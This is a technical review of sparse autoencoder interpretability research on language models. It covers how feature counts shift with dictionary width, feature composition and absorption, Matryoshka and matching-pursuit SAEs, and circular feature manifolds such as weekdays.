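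Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the narrow SAE. Leask and colleagues linked a narrow-SAE latent to a wide-SAE latent whenever their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then grouped all latents connected by a chain of links. They replaced each group's narrow latents with its wide ones. Swapping whole groups matters because one wide latent can resemble two narrow ones, and removing only one of those would leave part of the content counted twice.

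Adding all 657 novel latents cut the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%, roughly half of the distance to the wide SAE's error. L0 rose because nothing had been removed. Swapping in the reconstruction latents covered the rest of the distance and brought L0 back down. Most single swaps raised the error a little, but the average swap lowered it, so a minority must have helped a lot. Together, the reconstruction latents account for about as much of the improvement as the novel ones, so despite their name they do more than represent the old content in a sparser form.

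### Forty-three per cent or a third

Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) are novel. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) instead cites Leask and colleagues for the finding that only one-third of the latents are novel when the dictionary doubles. That figure seems to come from the earlier post, whose summary gives about 35% novel and 65% similar, although its results give the count of 657. Counting only the novel latents that lowered the error still leaves 41%. The one-third figure may be an average over several pairs of widths, since the researchers compared many, but it is too low for the first doubling.

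Either figure is better than it seems, because a doubled dictionary needs half of its latents to keep what the old one had. At most 50% can be new. The SAE with 1,536 latents uses 879 of them for content that previously needed 768, so of the 768 extra latents, 111 went to finer versions of old content and 657 to something else. If a third were the right figure, 256 would have gone to finer versions and 512 to something else.

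If GPT-2 had a few thousand features, the share of new latents should drop sharply once the SAE width passed that number. In the post's rough test of this, Bussmann and Leask started with the narrowest SAE, went through the wider ones in order, and added every latent whose cosine with everything collected so far was below 0.7. They called the result Frankenstein's SAE. Their largest version pooled seven SAEs with 97,536 latents and kept about 40,000, or 41%. A smaller version with 10,485 latents appears to pool the five SAEs up to width 12,288, in which case it kept 44% of 23,808. The SAEs with 24,576 and 49,152 latents then added about 30,000 from their 73,728, or 40%. So the share of latents without a close match hardly changed between the first doubling and the sixth.

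But the cosine test can also label a latent novel when it only combines known features. Suppose a wide SAE's atom is an equally weighted sum of n perpendicular atoms that the narrow SAE already has. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√n: 0.71 for two atoms, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. With a threshold of 0.7, a merged pair barely counts as known, and every larger combination counts as novel. At the first doubling, the error test rules this out for most latents, because adding a sum of directions the narrow SAE already reconstructs would have raised the error. For the larger pools, nobody reports an equivalent check on each latent, and there are signs of overlap. When Bussmann and Leask added novel latents from many widths, reconstruction started to get worse because the latents shared directions and their sum overshot along them. They had to retrain the atoms on 100 million tokens to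 fix this.

After retraining, the version with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. It also used far more latents per token. Even the version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width. As one reader of the post pointed out, any SAE can lower its error by using more latents per token, so error and L0 need to be judged together.

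Bussmann and Leask chose the threshold of 0.7 by looking at the data. They call it somewhat arbitrary, but note that most latents with a cosine below about 0.7 lower the error, while most above it raise the error. When Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, this change came at 0.4, so they used that threshold instead. A latent with a cosine of 0.5 to its nearest relative therefore counts as old in Gemma but new in GPT-2. The number of new features depends on the threshold, but the existence of both kinds doesn't, since in both models low-cosine latents tend to lower the error and high-cosine ones tend to raise it. Training noise accounts for few of the new features, since 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 when the researchers compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width.

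### Why a wide SAE merges features

Some reconstruction latents had a high cosine with several narrow latents. Splitting can't explain these, because a latent that splits off from a broad one should have a high cosine with only that one. Leask and colleagues interpret them as feature composition, where one latent represents a combination of features that could occur separately.

They illustrate this with Smith's example of three colours and three shapes. Six atoms are enough to describe every object, but a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one latent to represent it.

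The L1 penalty favors the merger because one atom along the sum of two perpendicular atoms has a penalty of √2, while the two separate atoms have a total penalty of 2. If the two atoms have a cosine of s, the merged atom's penalty is √(2 + 2s), which is 1.73 at s = 0.5. The reduction shrinks as s increases and reaches zero only at s = 1. SAEs that keep the K largest latents have no L1 penalty, but they also favor merging because it frees one of the K places for another latent.

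Demian Till made this argument in early 2024, and added that an SAE might learn a common combination instead of a rare feature. Under the loss from the opening section, ‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁, a feature with coefficient a and a perfect atom adds 2λa − λ² to the loss. With λ = 0.1, two perpendicular features with coefficient 1 add 0.38 if they have separate atoms and 0.27 if they share a merged one, so merging lowers the loss by 0.11 on every token where both occur. A third feature adds 1 whenever it occurs without an atom and 0.19 with one, so giving it an atom lowers the loss by 0.81. If the SAE has one spare latent, using it for the merged pair lowers the loss more when the pair occurs more than about eight times as often as the third feature. Word and topic frequencies in text differ by factors of thousands, so many pairs will meet this condition.

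Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this on data with known features in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*. The data had four features in two categories, like two colours and two shapes, and every data point contained one from each. A small network compressed the four feature strengths into two numbers, and the team trained SAEs on those. When the two features in a data point always had the same strength, the SAEs learned the combinations, and only one of five training runs found even one of the original features. When the strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. Some settings occasionally produced the original features, but other runs with the same settings found the combinations and had a lower loss.

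Readers objected that the experiment was partly biased against the SAE. If every data point combines a colour and a shape in equal strength, all the points lie on the diagonals between the colour and shape axes. Nothing in the data favours the original axes, so the diagonals are the better description, and an SAE that finds them is working correctly. Anders accepted this for the dataset with equal strengths. In language models too, if two features always occur together, no method that uses only activations can separate them, and evidence that they are distinct would have to come from how later layers use them.

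The objection doesn't apply to a version of the experiment in which 75% of the data points contained a single feature, because the original axes are then visible in the data. More SAEs found the axes in this version, but none of the settings the team tried made them do so reliably, and adding a penalty for similar atoms didn't help. Till remarked in the comments that many of the SAEs hadn't reached the best solution for their own loss, which may be peculiar to two dimensions, so some of the failures could be due to poor training.

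### Taking atoms apart

If a wide SAE's atoms are sums of vectors from a shorter list, dictionary learning on the atoms might recover that list. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of their second-widest SAE. It had 2,304 latents, or meta-latents, with an average of four active per atom. Because there were so few training examples, they trained it for 2,000 passes over the data.

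The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the atoms. If both the atoms and the meta-latents pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the best four of the 2,304 meta-latents would capture well under 10% of an atom. So the atoms share parts, which nearly perpendicular features in a flat list would not.

The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These parts are sensible, but none of Einstein's is specific to him. The information that identifies him must lie in the exact proportions of the meta-latents or in the part of the latent that the meta-SAE fails to reproduce, which averages 45% of a latent's variance.

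To check that such breakdowns were more than a few good examples, the team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge. For each of 1,000 latents, it read descriptions of the active meta-latents and had to pick the latent's own description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers came from random latents, so getting the broad topic right is usually enough. Some information also leaks, because GPT-4o-mini had written each meta-latent's description from the descriptions of all the latents that use it, including the one it later had to identify. The leak is probably small, since about 85 latents use each meta-latent.

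Many meta-latents closely resemble latents of the 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on activations. When the team replaced the meta-SAE's atoms with the most similar atoms from an ordinary SAE of similar width and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. So a wide SAE's atoms are approximately sums of a narrow SAE's atoms, and two quite different training procedures find similar atoms.

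### Does it follow that no width is right?

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all.

The conclusion about SAEs holds up well because the two faults, missing features and merging them, overlap. Without that overlap, an intermediate width might avoid both. The SAE with 49,152 latents has atoms that decompose into shared pieces, and it is probably still incomplete, since doubling the width again lowers the error further. Under the L1 penalty, a frequent pair of features can get its own latent before a rare feature does, so an SAE can begin merging features long before it has found them all. Practical tests didn't identify a best width either. When single latents were used to predict known properties of text, such as its language or whether an Amazon review was positive,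 the best width varied across eight datasets.

The claim that the latents aren't atomic is weaker, because it depends on the size of the meta-SAE. With 2,304 meta-latents, the Einstein latent splits into six parts, but with 49,152, every latent could have a meta-latent to itself and not split at all. The question of which width is correct therefore applies to the meta-SAE too, and the experiment doesn't show that 2,304 is the right one. Shared parts also don't prove that a latent is a spurious merger. If a network gave "labrador" its own direction, partly aligned with "dog" because later layers treat the two alike in most respects, a meta-SAE would find "dog" inside "labrador" even though both were in the ground-truth dictionary.

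The comparisons in the table hold L0 nearly fixed, so they can't settle whether the larger SAEs' extra latents are all combinations of a few thousand parts. The SAEs with 3,072 and 49,152 latents both have an L0 of 42.4, and the wider one's error is 36% lower. We would expect this even with no new features if each of the wider SAE's active latents replaced several of the narrow SAE's latents. To test this, we could let the narrow SAE use as many latents per token as it needs and see whether its error falls to the same level.

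Other results count against a list that short. The 628 latents that lowered the narrow SAE's error captured something its atoms had missed, and the parts in the meta-SAE leave almost half of the larger atoms' variance unexplained. Most likely, the wider SAEs contain both new features and new combinations of old ones. If so, the number of latents is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of features. The study's results are all compatible with a list of 20,000 features, a list of 20 million, or one with no natural end. Leask and colleagues also studied only two small models and no dictionary near the size of Anthropic's.

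One reader of the stitching post proposed counting how often latents occur together to tell some of these cases apart. When a latent splits into three, the three may be alternatives that rarely occur together, like breeds of dog, or they may often be active in mixtures, in which case they are coordinates of a space with two or more dimensions. According to the reply, a single weekday latent in the narrowest SAE becomes separate latents for the individual days in the SAE with 49,152 latents, and its atom lies near the average of theirs. The reply also reports latents that cover several days, so even this simple family doesn't split cleanly into seven latents.

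### Choosing a width by description length

There is a reply to the claim that width is a matter of taste. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations at a given level of error. They imagine sending each activation to a friend who already has the dictionary. The message has to name the active latents and give their strengths. Naming one of D latents takes log₂ D bits, and stating its strength takes B bits, so the cost per token is at most about

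L0 × (B + log₂ D)

More width lowers L0 but makes every latent longer to name. For an SAE on GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the cost is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme is a dictionary with one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues put its cost at 13,993 bits, but that multiplies the two terms that their formula adds. Added together they come to about 2,006, which is still more than the SAE needs. (The SAE is also at an advantage here, as it loses 7% of the variance and the other two lose nothing.)

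The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which matter for the trivial list with one atom per training token. For 300 million tokens, naming an atom takes 28 bits and giving its strength takes 7, so the formula gives 35 bits per token and the trivial list easily scores best. But sending its dictionary takes another 5,376 bits per token, because each token has its own atom. The dictionary of the SAE with 25,000 latents takes less than half a bit per token when spread over the same data. Ayonrinde and colleagues drop this term because it doesn't grow with the amount of data, which is true only for a dictionary of fixed length. Having a fixed length is also what separates a substantive finite dictionary from the trivial one.

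Doubling the width adds one bit to the index of every latent. At 24,576 latents and 7 bits per strength, each active latent takes 21.6 bits to describe, and doubling the width raises this to 22.6. Doubling therefore shortens the description only if it lowers L0 by more than 4.4% with no loss of accuracy. This gives a definite stopping point, whereas training for sparsity alone would keep favoring wider SAEs.

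The same principle can limit composition. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they occur together on 1%. Recording which latents are active then takes an average of 0.938 bits per token with two latents (A and B) and 0.954 with three (A alone, B alone, both). Two latents are therefore better, even though adding the third always lowers L0. If A and B occur together on 5% of tokens, three latents take 0.859 bits and are better. The break-even point is about 2.5%, or 2.5 times the rate expected by chance.

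For the coloured shapes, by contrast, the nine merged latents give a shorter description than the original six, even if colour and shape are independent. Every object has exactly one colour and one shape, so the merged latents can replace the original ones completely. If all nine combinations are equally common, recording which latents are active takes 5.5 bits per object with the original six and 4.5 with the merged nine. The merged latents also need only one strength per object instead of two. The shortest description of the data can therefore still differ from the list of features the network uses, both in cases like this one and when features are strongly correlated.

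Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method only on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, where they trained SAEs of many widths to the same error. The SAE with the shortest description had atoms that were pen strokes shared by many digits. Wider SAEs had atoms resembling whole digits, and narrower ones had small fragments. They also cite an earlier Anthropic experiment on synthetic data, in which a measure related to description length changed direction at the correct number of features. If language models have a finite list of features, we can apparently use this kind of measure to find its length.

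For now the answer depends on how much error the researcher will accept, since the definition picks the best SAE for a chosen tolerance, and a stricter tolerance may pick a wider one. Varying the tolerance could therefore test whether a finite list of features exists. As the tolerance gets stricter, the best width should stop growing near the noise level if there is a true list of m atoms, and keep growing if there are ever finer features. Running this test on a language model would require many SAEs at each of several tolerances, and Ayonrinde and colleagues list the need to train so many as a limitation.

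Bussmann and colleagues take another approach and train several dictionary widths at once inside a single SAE. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest, which makes it harder for their content to shift into narrower latents. On Gemma 2 2B, this produced atoms that overlapped less, a sign of less composition, but reconstruction error was slightly higher. The researcher still chooses the width of each nested level. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested design doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. A canonical dictionary would also need that consistency.

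## Hierarchical features and nested dictionaries

If a network has both a general "dog" feature (the parent) and a more specific "labrador" feature (the child), a matching dictionary would have a latent for each, and both would fire on a labrador. SAEs tend to lose the parent through splitting or absorption, so we need to know how much of this loss comes from the training method before we can tell whether a network has a hierarchy.

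### The first-letter experiment

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption in spelling, a hierarchy where the right answer is known for every token. For example, the parent is "starts with S", and the children are the words that start with S. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B and the SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents that Google DeepMind had released for it. Each prompt gave examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They recorded the activation at the new word's token.

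They trained 26 linear probes on these activations, one per letter. A linear probe is a classifier that looks for a direction separating tokens with a property from tokens without it. The probes show how much letter information a single direction can capture at a given layer. For each letter, the team picked the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's direction. No SAE's latents classified letters as well as the probes did. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many tokens, while those in SAEs with a high L0 caught more tokens but were wrong more often when they fired.

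In one layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, for example, a latent fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Another latent fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the first latent does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

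The team then removed latents one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. On "short", the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. When they deleted the S direction from its atom and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The network therefore uses an S direction on this token, which the SAE had moved into the atom for that one word. This is good evidence of a real parent feature because it depends on how the network uses the direction, not only on which tokens activate a latent.

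To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues define an absorption rate in four steps:

1. Find the latents that together detect a letter, starting with the best one and adding another whenever it raises the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splitting, such as one latent for capital L and one for lower-case l.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
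3. Estimate the effect of removing each active latent on those tokens. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. The measure probably undercounts, because it misses tokens where several latents share the absorbed direction and tokens where the parent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt and removing latents at the word changes little.

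Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, including some they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. The absorption rate rose with SAE width and fell with L0, but no setting eliminated it. A wider SAE has room for more single-word latents, and each of these can keep the parent latent from firing on its word.

### Why an optimal dictionary cannot hold both

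Absorption also occurs when the data have a perfect ground-truth dictionary. The same team trained an SAE with four latents on synthetic data made from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The team then made one feature (the child, present in 5% of the data) occur only together with another (the parent, present in 25%). The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's atom became the sum of the two features. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

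A small change to a correct dictionary shows why. Let d and l be the dog and labrador atoms, with cosine s between them, and let y be the labrador latent's activation on some token. Suppose we lower the dog latent's activation by εy and replace l with l + εd, for some small ε > 0. The reconstruction stays the same, because the new labrador atom supplies the dog component that was removed. The L1 penalty on the dog latent falls in proportion to εy. The new labrador atom has a length of about 1 + εs, so rescaling it to length one raises the labrador latent's activation by εsy. The total L1 penalty therefore falls in proportion to ε(1 − s)y, which is positive unless s = 1, when the two atoms are identical.

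The saving is possible because the dog latent is active whenever the labrador latent is, so its activation can always be reduced. If labradors sometimes occurred without dogs, the dog latent would need a negative activation on those tokens to cancel the extra dog content, which ReLU does not allow.

Dorrell derives a general condition that every latent d in an optimal dictionary has to meet:

−cos θ_d ∈ Conv{ z̄ / |min z̄| : z_d = 0 }

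Here cos θ_d is the list of cosines between atom d and all the atoms, and z̄ is the list of latent activations on a token, minus each latent's average. The minimum is over all tokens, separately for each latent. Conv is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points from tokens where latent d is off.

The condition is simpler for two latents, d and j. It uses the ratio of j's activation on a token to j's average activation over all tokens. The value of 1 − cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest of these ratios on tokens where d is off. If d is "dog" and j is "labrador", j is off whenever d is off, so every ratio is 0 and cos θ must be 1. If d and j are unrelated and j fires on 1% of tokens, always with the same strength, the smallest ratio is 0 and the largest is 100. Since 1 − cos θ is always between 0 and 2, any angle is allowed.

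Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition because both produce mutually exclusive latents. Splitting gives each breed its own latent, while absorption gives only some breeds their own latents and uses another for all remaining dogs. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular atoms are stable as long as some tokens contain none of them.

Dorrell's check on GPT-2 Small applied this condition to pairs of latents and found no violations on familiar text but some on French. Sampled sets of up to 100 latents also met the condition on the familiar text. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but German Wikipedia and computer code did. In code, for example, a latent for stray spaces was on whenever a second latent fired inside nested indentation. On web text, that second latent marks islands and beaches and is unrelated to the first. The SAE was trained on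 layer 8, and activations from other layers also produced violations, with more in layers farther from layer 8.

The violations show that the test can fail, but for rare latents a pass means little. Suppose a child latent fires on one token in a thousand with strength 1, so that its average activation is 0.001. If its atom is perpendicular to the parent's, a single activation of strength 0.001 on a token where the parent is off is enough for the pair to pass. Dorrell also tested only sufficiently active latents, which probably leaves out many single-word latents like the one for "short".

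Absorption can still occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another of Chanin and colleagues' synthetic tests, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. A dictionary with the true atoms passes Dorrell's pairwise condition here because the child sometimes fires alone at full strength. But when both features were present, the trained SAE's parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00, and the child's atom had absorbed part of the parent, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. Dorrell's condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. Dorrell also derives it for ideal coefficients and an L1 penalty, while real SAEs have a simple encoder and often no L1 penalty.

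### Training several widths at once

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, changes the loss so that the parent is worth keeping. Bussmann and colleagues choose a series of widths m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last being the full dictionary, and minimise

Σₘ ‖x − (z₁D₁ + … + zₘDₘ + c)‖²

plus a standard auxiliary term. The encoder computes the latent activations once. The first term of the sum measures how well the first m₁ latents reconstruct the activation on their own, the second does the same for the first m₂, and so on.

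Suppose a nested dictionary has two latents and is trained at widths 1 and 2. A token contains "dog" and "labrador", each with strength 1, and their atoms are perpendicular. In the clean solution, the first latent represents "dog" and the second represents "labrador". The squared error is 1 at width 1, because the labrador part is missing, and 0 at width 2. In the absorbed solution, the first latent is off and the second represents the sum, so the squared error at width 1 rises to 2. Absorption also reduces the L1 penalty, but with λ = 0.1 this reduction is much smaller than the added error of 1, even if the penalty is applied at both widths, so the clean solution has the lower loss. In an ordinary SAE, the two solutions differ only in the L1 penalty, so the absorbed solution has the lower loss.

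This works only if one of the nested widths falls between the parent and the child. If both latents are among the first m₁, every term in the sum includes both, and absorbing the parent adds no extra loss. With fixed widths, the method therefore protects against absorption only when the child is in a later group than its parent. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the widths at random at each training step, so that, in principle, any two latents are sometimes separated.

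Their synthetic data had 20 features arranged in a tree. A child could occur only when its parent did, and each feature had its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on these data, each with 20 latents, and chose the Matryoshka SAE's nested widths at random. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, and the atoms of parents and children overlapped heavily. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing, and the atoms matched the true directions with only small overlaps.

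The method can therefore recover a finite hierarchy, at least under favourable conditions. The SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features, and training adjusted the penalty until L0 matched the true average of 1.23. The data had 20 features in 20 dimensions, so there was no superposition, and superposition is the main reason for using SAEs on language models.

A second test used a small transformer trained on simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, such as "she", "girl" and names like Lily. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average L0 kept a latent for female words without such gaps, alongside separate latents for Lily and Sue.

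### Results on Gemma 2 2B

For the main test, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. The nested widths were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They compared them with six existing types of SAE, including BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens so that L0 averages a chosen number. The Matryoshka SAEs use the same rule, so BatchTopK is the closest comparison. At an L0 of 40 the two did as follows:

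| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions were slightly less accurate, but when the researchers fed both types of reconstruction back into Gemma, its predictions got worse by about the same amount at higher L0. Training the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer.

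They also used the latents to predict known properties of text in 35 yes-or-no tasks covering professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. A probe on the single most relevant latent did better with Matryoshka SAEs than with BatchTopK SAEs at every L0, and better than with any other type at low L0. In another test, they trained a classifier on biased data, in which all nurses were female, for example, and then removed the latents that encoded gender. The Matryoshka SAEs separated profession from gender considerably better than the other types.

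Widening the dictionary usually makes ordinary SAEs worse at these tasks, but the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all measures across widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000.

Matryoshka atoms also shared less with one another than BatchTopK atoms did. Bussmann and colleagues repeated the meta-SAE experiment, in which a second SAE breaks the first one's atoms into parts, on dictionaries with up to 36,864 latents. At the largest width, the parts explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka atoms and 55% in the BatchTopK atoms, so nesting reduced the overlap but left most of it.

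The gains did not appear in one of the few settings where the true features of a trained network are partly known. On small transformers trained only on chess or Othello games, the researchers compared latents with known properties of the board. The Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the others at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. The researchers suggest that an L0 of 150 is too high for the chess model, whose activations have only 512 dimensions. The test may also reveal little about hierarchy, since a property like "there is a knight on this square" has no obvious parent among the others.

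### Choosing atoms one at a time

Another way to allow for hierarchies is to change the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes all its latent activations in one step. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced this with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It finds the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains for a set number of steps. What remains after each step is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. This suits hierarchies in which children are perpendicular to their parents, which earlier work had reported in language models.

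They tested this on a tree like Bussmann and colleagues', with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. When the siblings' directions overlapped only slightly, ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart, but its atoms for siblings pointed partly away from each other. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the parent-child and the sibling structure. Its results also got worse as the overlap between siblings grew, and at high overlap it recovered neither structure well.

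The distortion between siblings probably comes from the nested loss. If the first group contains only parents, the parent's atom reduces the error most when it includes the average of its children, so the parent latent no longer represents the parent feature alone. The children's atoms then have to correct for that average. In the extreme case where every token with the parent has exactly one of three equally common, perpendicular children, the corrected atoms have a cosine of −0.5 with each other instead of 0.

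Matching pursuit doesn't by itself prevent absorption. An atom for "dog plus labrador" would match a labrador activation better than either separate atom, so the algorithm would choose it first if it were in the dictionary. Training avoided such atoms on this synthetic tree, but the paper doesn't prove that it always will. Costa and colleagues tested the method mainly on image models and on models that combine images and text, where it explained more variance than ordinary SAEs at the same L0. They present it as a tool for studying structures that ordinary SAEs miss, not as a better SAE in general, and warn that it may do badly where features aren't hierarchical.

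### How far the hierarchy depends on the chosen widths

The researcher sets the nested widths of a Matryoshka SAE by hand, so a neat hierarchy in its latents could partly reflect that choice. Bussmann and colleagues did vary the widths, in shorter training runs of 200 million tokens. With 65,536 latents they compared their usual five groups with three and ten:

- With three groups, the first containing 8,192 latents, Gemma's predictions suffered less from the reconstruction, but absorption was higher.
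- With ten groups, the first containing only 384 latents, there was slightly less absorption, but predictions suffered much more and the latents were harder to describe in words.

Another variant kept the nested design but weighted each width in proportion to the number of latents it added, so the full dictionary counted most. Its predictions were about as good as BatchTopK's, but absorption rose again. In tests with 16,000 latents, random widths performed similarly to fixed ones overall but slightly worse on probing and on separating gender from profession.

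They conclude that the exact number of groups isn't critical and that five is a reasonable compromise. But the results also mean that the strength of the hierarchy is adjustable. An SAE with a single group is an ordinary SAE. With more or smaller early groups, general content shifts towards the first latents and reconstruction gets steadily worse. No variant clearly fits Gemma's own structure better than the others.

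The comparisons also covered only benchmark scores. If Gemma has a definite set of general features, the same parents should appear whether the first group has 384, 2,048 or 8,192 latents, but Bussmann and colleagues don't report whether they do. The nearest evidence comes from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which used the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and the same width. In each of seven rounds, it trained a Matryoshka SAE, kept the early latents that mattered most to Gemma's predictions, and reset everything else before the next round. A core of 197 latents was chosen in both of the last two rounds. When this core was replaced with random directions, the SAE gradually stopped using them during training, so the 197 original directions are useful.

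This doesn't establish that Gemma has a fixed top level. The method copies the encoder directions of the chosen latents into the next round and freezes them, so a latent that persists has stayed useful but hasn't been found again independently. Persistence also depended on the sparsity setting. In a trial with four rounds per setting, few latents carried over when the SAE could use 20 to 80 latents per token, many did at 160 and 320, and training could collapse at 640.

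A deeper problem is that a Matryoshka SAE could learn a parent feature that the network doesn't have, even with better-chosen widths. Suppose a network has ten atoms for dog breeds, each with a cosine of 0.5 to the others, and no separate atom for "dog". A latent pointing along their average would reconstruct 55% of the squared length of each, which makes it an excellent choice for the first group. The SAE would then learn a "dog" parent with ten children. If every dog in the data has exactly one breed, this hierarchy and the flat list of ten atoms produce the same activations, so no method that uses only activations can tell them apart.

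Tokens about dogs of no particular breed would help show whether the parent "dog" is a real feature, because "dog" would then appear alone. Experiments on the network can help too, like the one that removed the S direction from the latent for "short". If later layers respond to the shared part of the breed atoms the same way for every breed, the parent is a feature the network uses. Bussmann and colleagues' benchmarks include the first-letter task, which includes a causal test, so the parents for spelling are well supported. Nobody has run such a test for most other parents in a Matryoshka SAE.

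Nesting also provides little evidence about whether the set of features is finite. The last of the five groups contains 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary, and only the final term of the loss includes them. Among themselves, these latents are under the same pressure to split, merge and absorb as the latents of an ordinary SAE. A wider Matryoshka SAE could keep the same parents and still find finer children, so a stable top level would be compatible with either a fixed hierarchy or one that keeps dividing.

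## Features that form a circle or another continuous shape

The nested dictionaries in the last section still represent every feature as a single direction, so they can only cover a feature manifold, such as a circle for the time of year, with many narrow latents. How badly this distorts the count of features depends on how common such shapes are in language models and whether SAEs keep adding latents to them.

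### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Points spread over a plane may represent separate features rather than a single two-dimensional one. The two coordinates may be independent, as latitude and longitude might be, in which case each is its own feature. Or some points may lie on a line and the rest off it, as when each breed of dog has its own axis, and then the shape is made up of separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates reveals either pattern.

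"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" uses SAEs to look for irreducible features, on the reasoning that an SAE would cover such a feature with many atoms at small angles to one another. It groups the atoms of SAEs for GPT-2 Small by cosine similarity, reconstructs the activations from one group at a time, and examines the resulting clouds of points. In one cloud, the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order. Two others contain the months and the years of the twentieth century. SAEs for Mistral 7B also have circles for days and months. Most of these clouds vary most along a direction that corresponds to the feature's strength. The circle's radius changes with that strength, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

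To see whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. The researchers then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the entire activation did, so the circle's plane held nearly all the information about the word that the later layers used. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as by guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for this arithmetic.

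*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes defining a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. The set can have one member (the feature is present or absent), or it can form a tree, an interval or a circle. Under this definition, a finite list of features can include some that have infinitely many values.

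If nearby values get nearby directions and different values get different ones, the representation has the same overall form as the set of values, so an interval gives a curve and a circle gives a loop. In embeddings from an OpenAI model (vectors that summarise a whole text), colour names lie on a loop in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie on a curve, and their order along it has a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. The loop is not a neat circle, and the curve is not a straight line. Even the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B, which look flat in a two-dimensional plot, bend into a third dimension.

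The bending may be useful to the network. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums of an activation's numbers. Such a sum can recover a value from a simple arc, but not the value's square or cube. If the curve bends through more dimensions, a weighted sum can recover those as well. So a feature that represents a single number may occupy many dimensions, and an SAE has to cover all of them.

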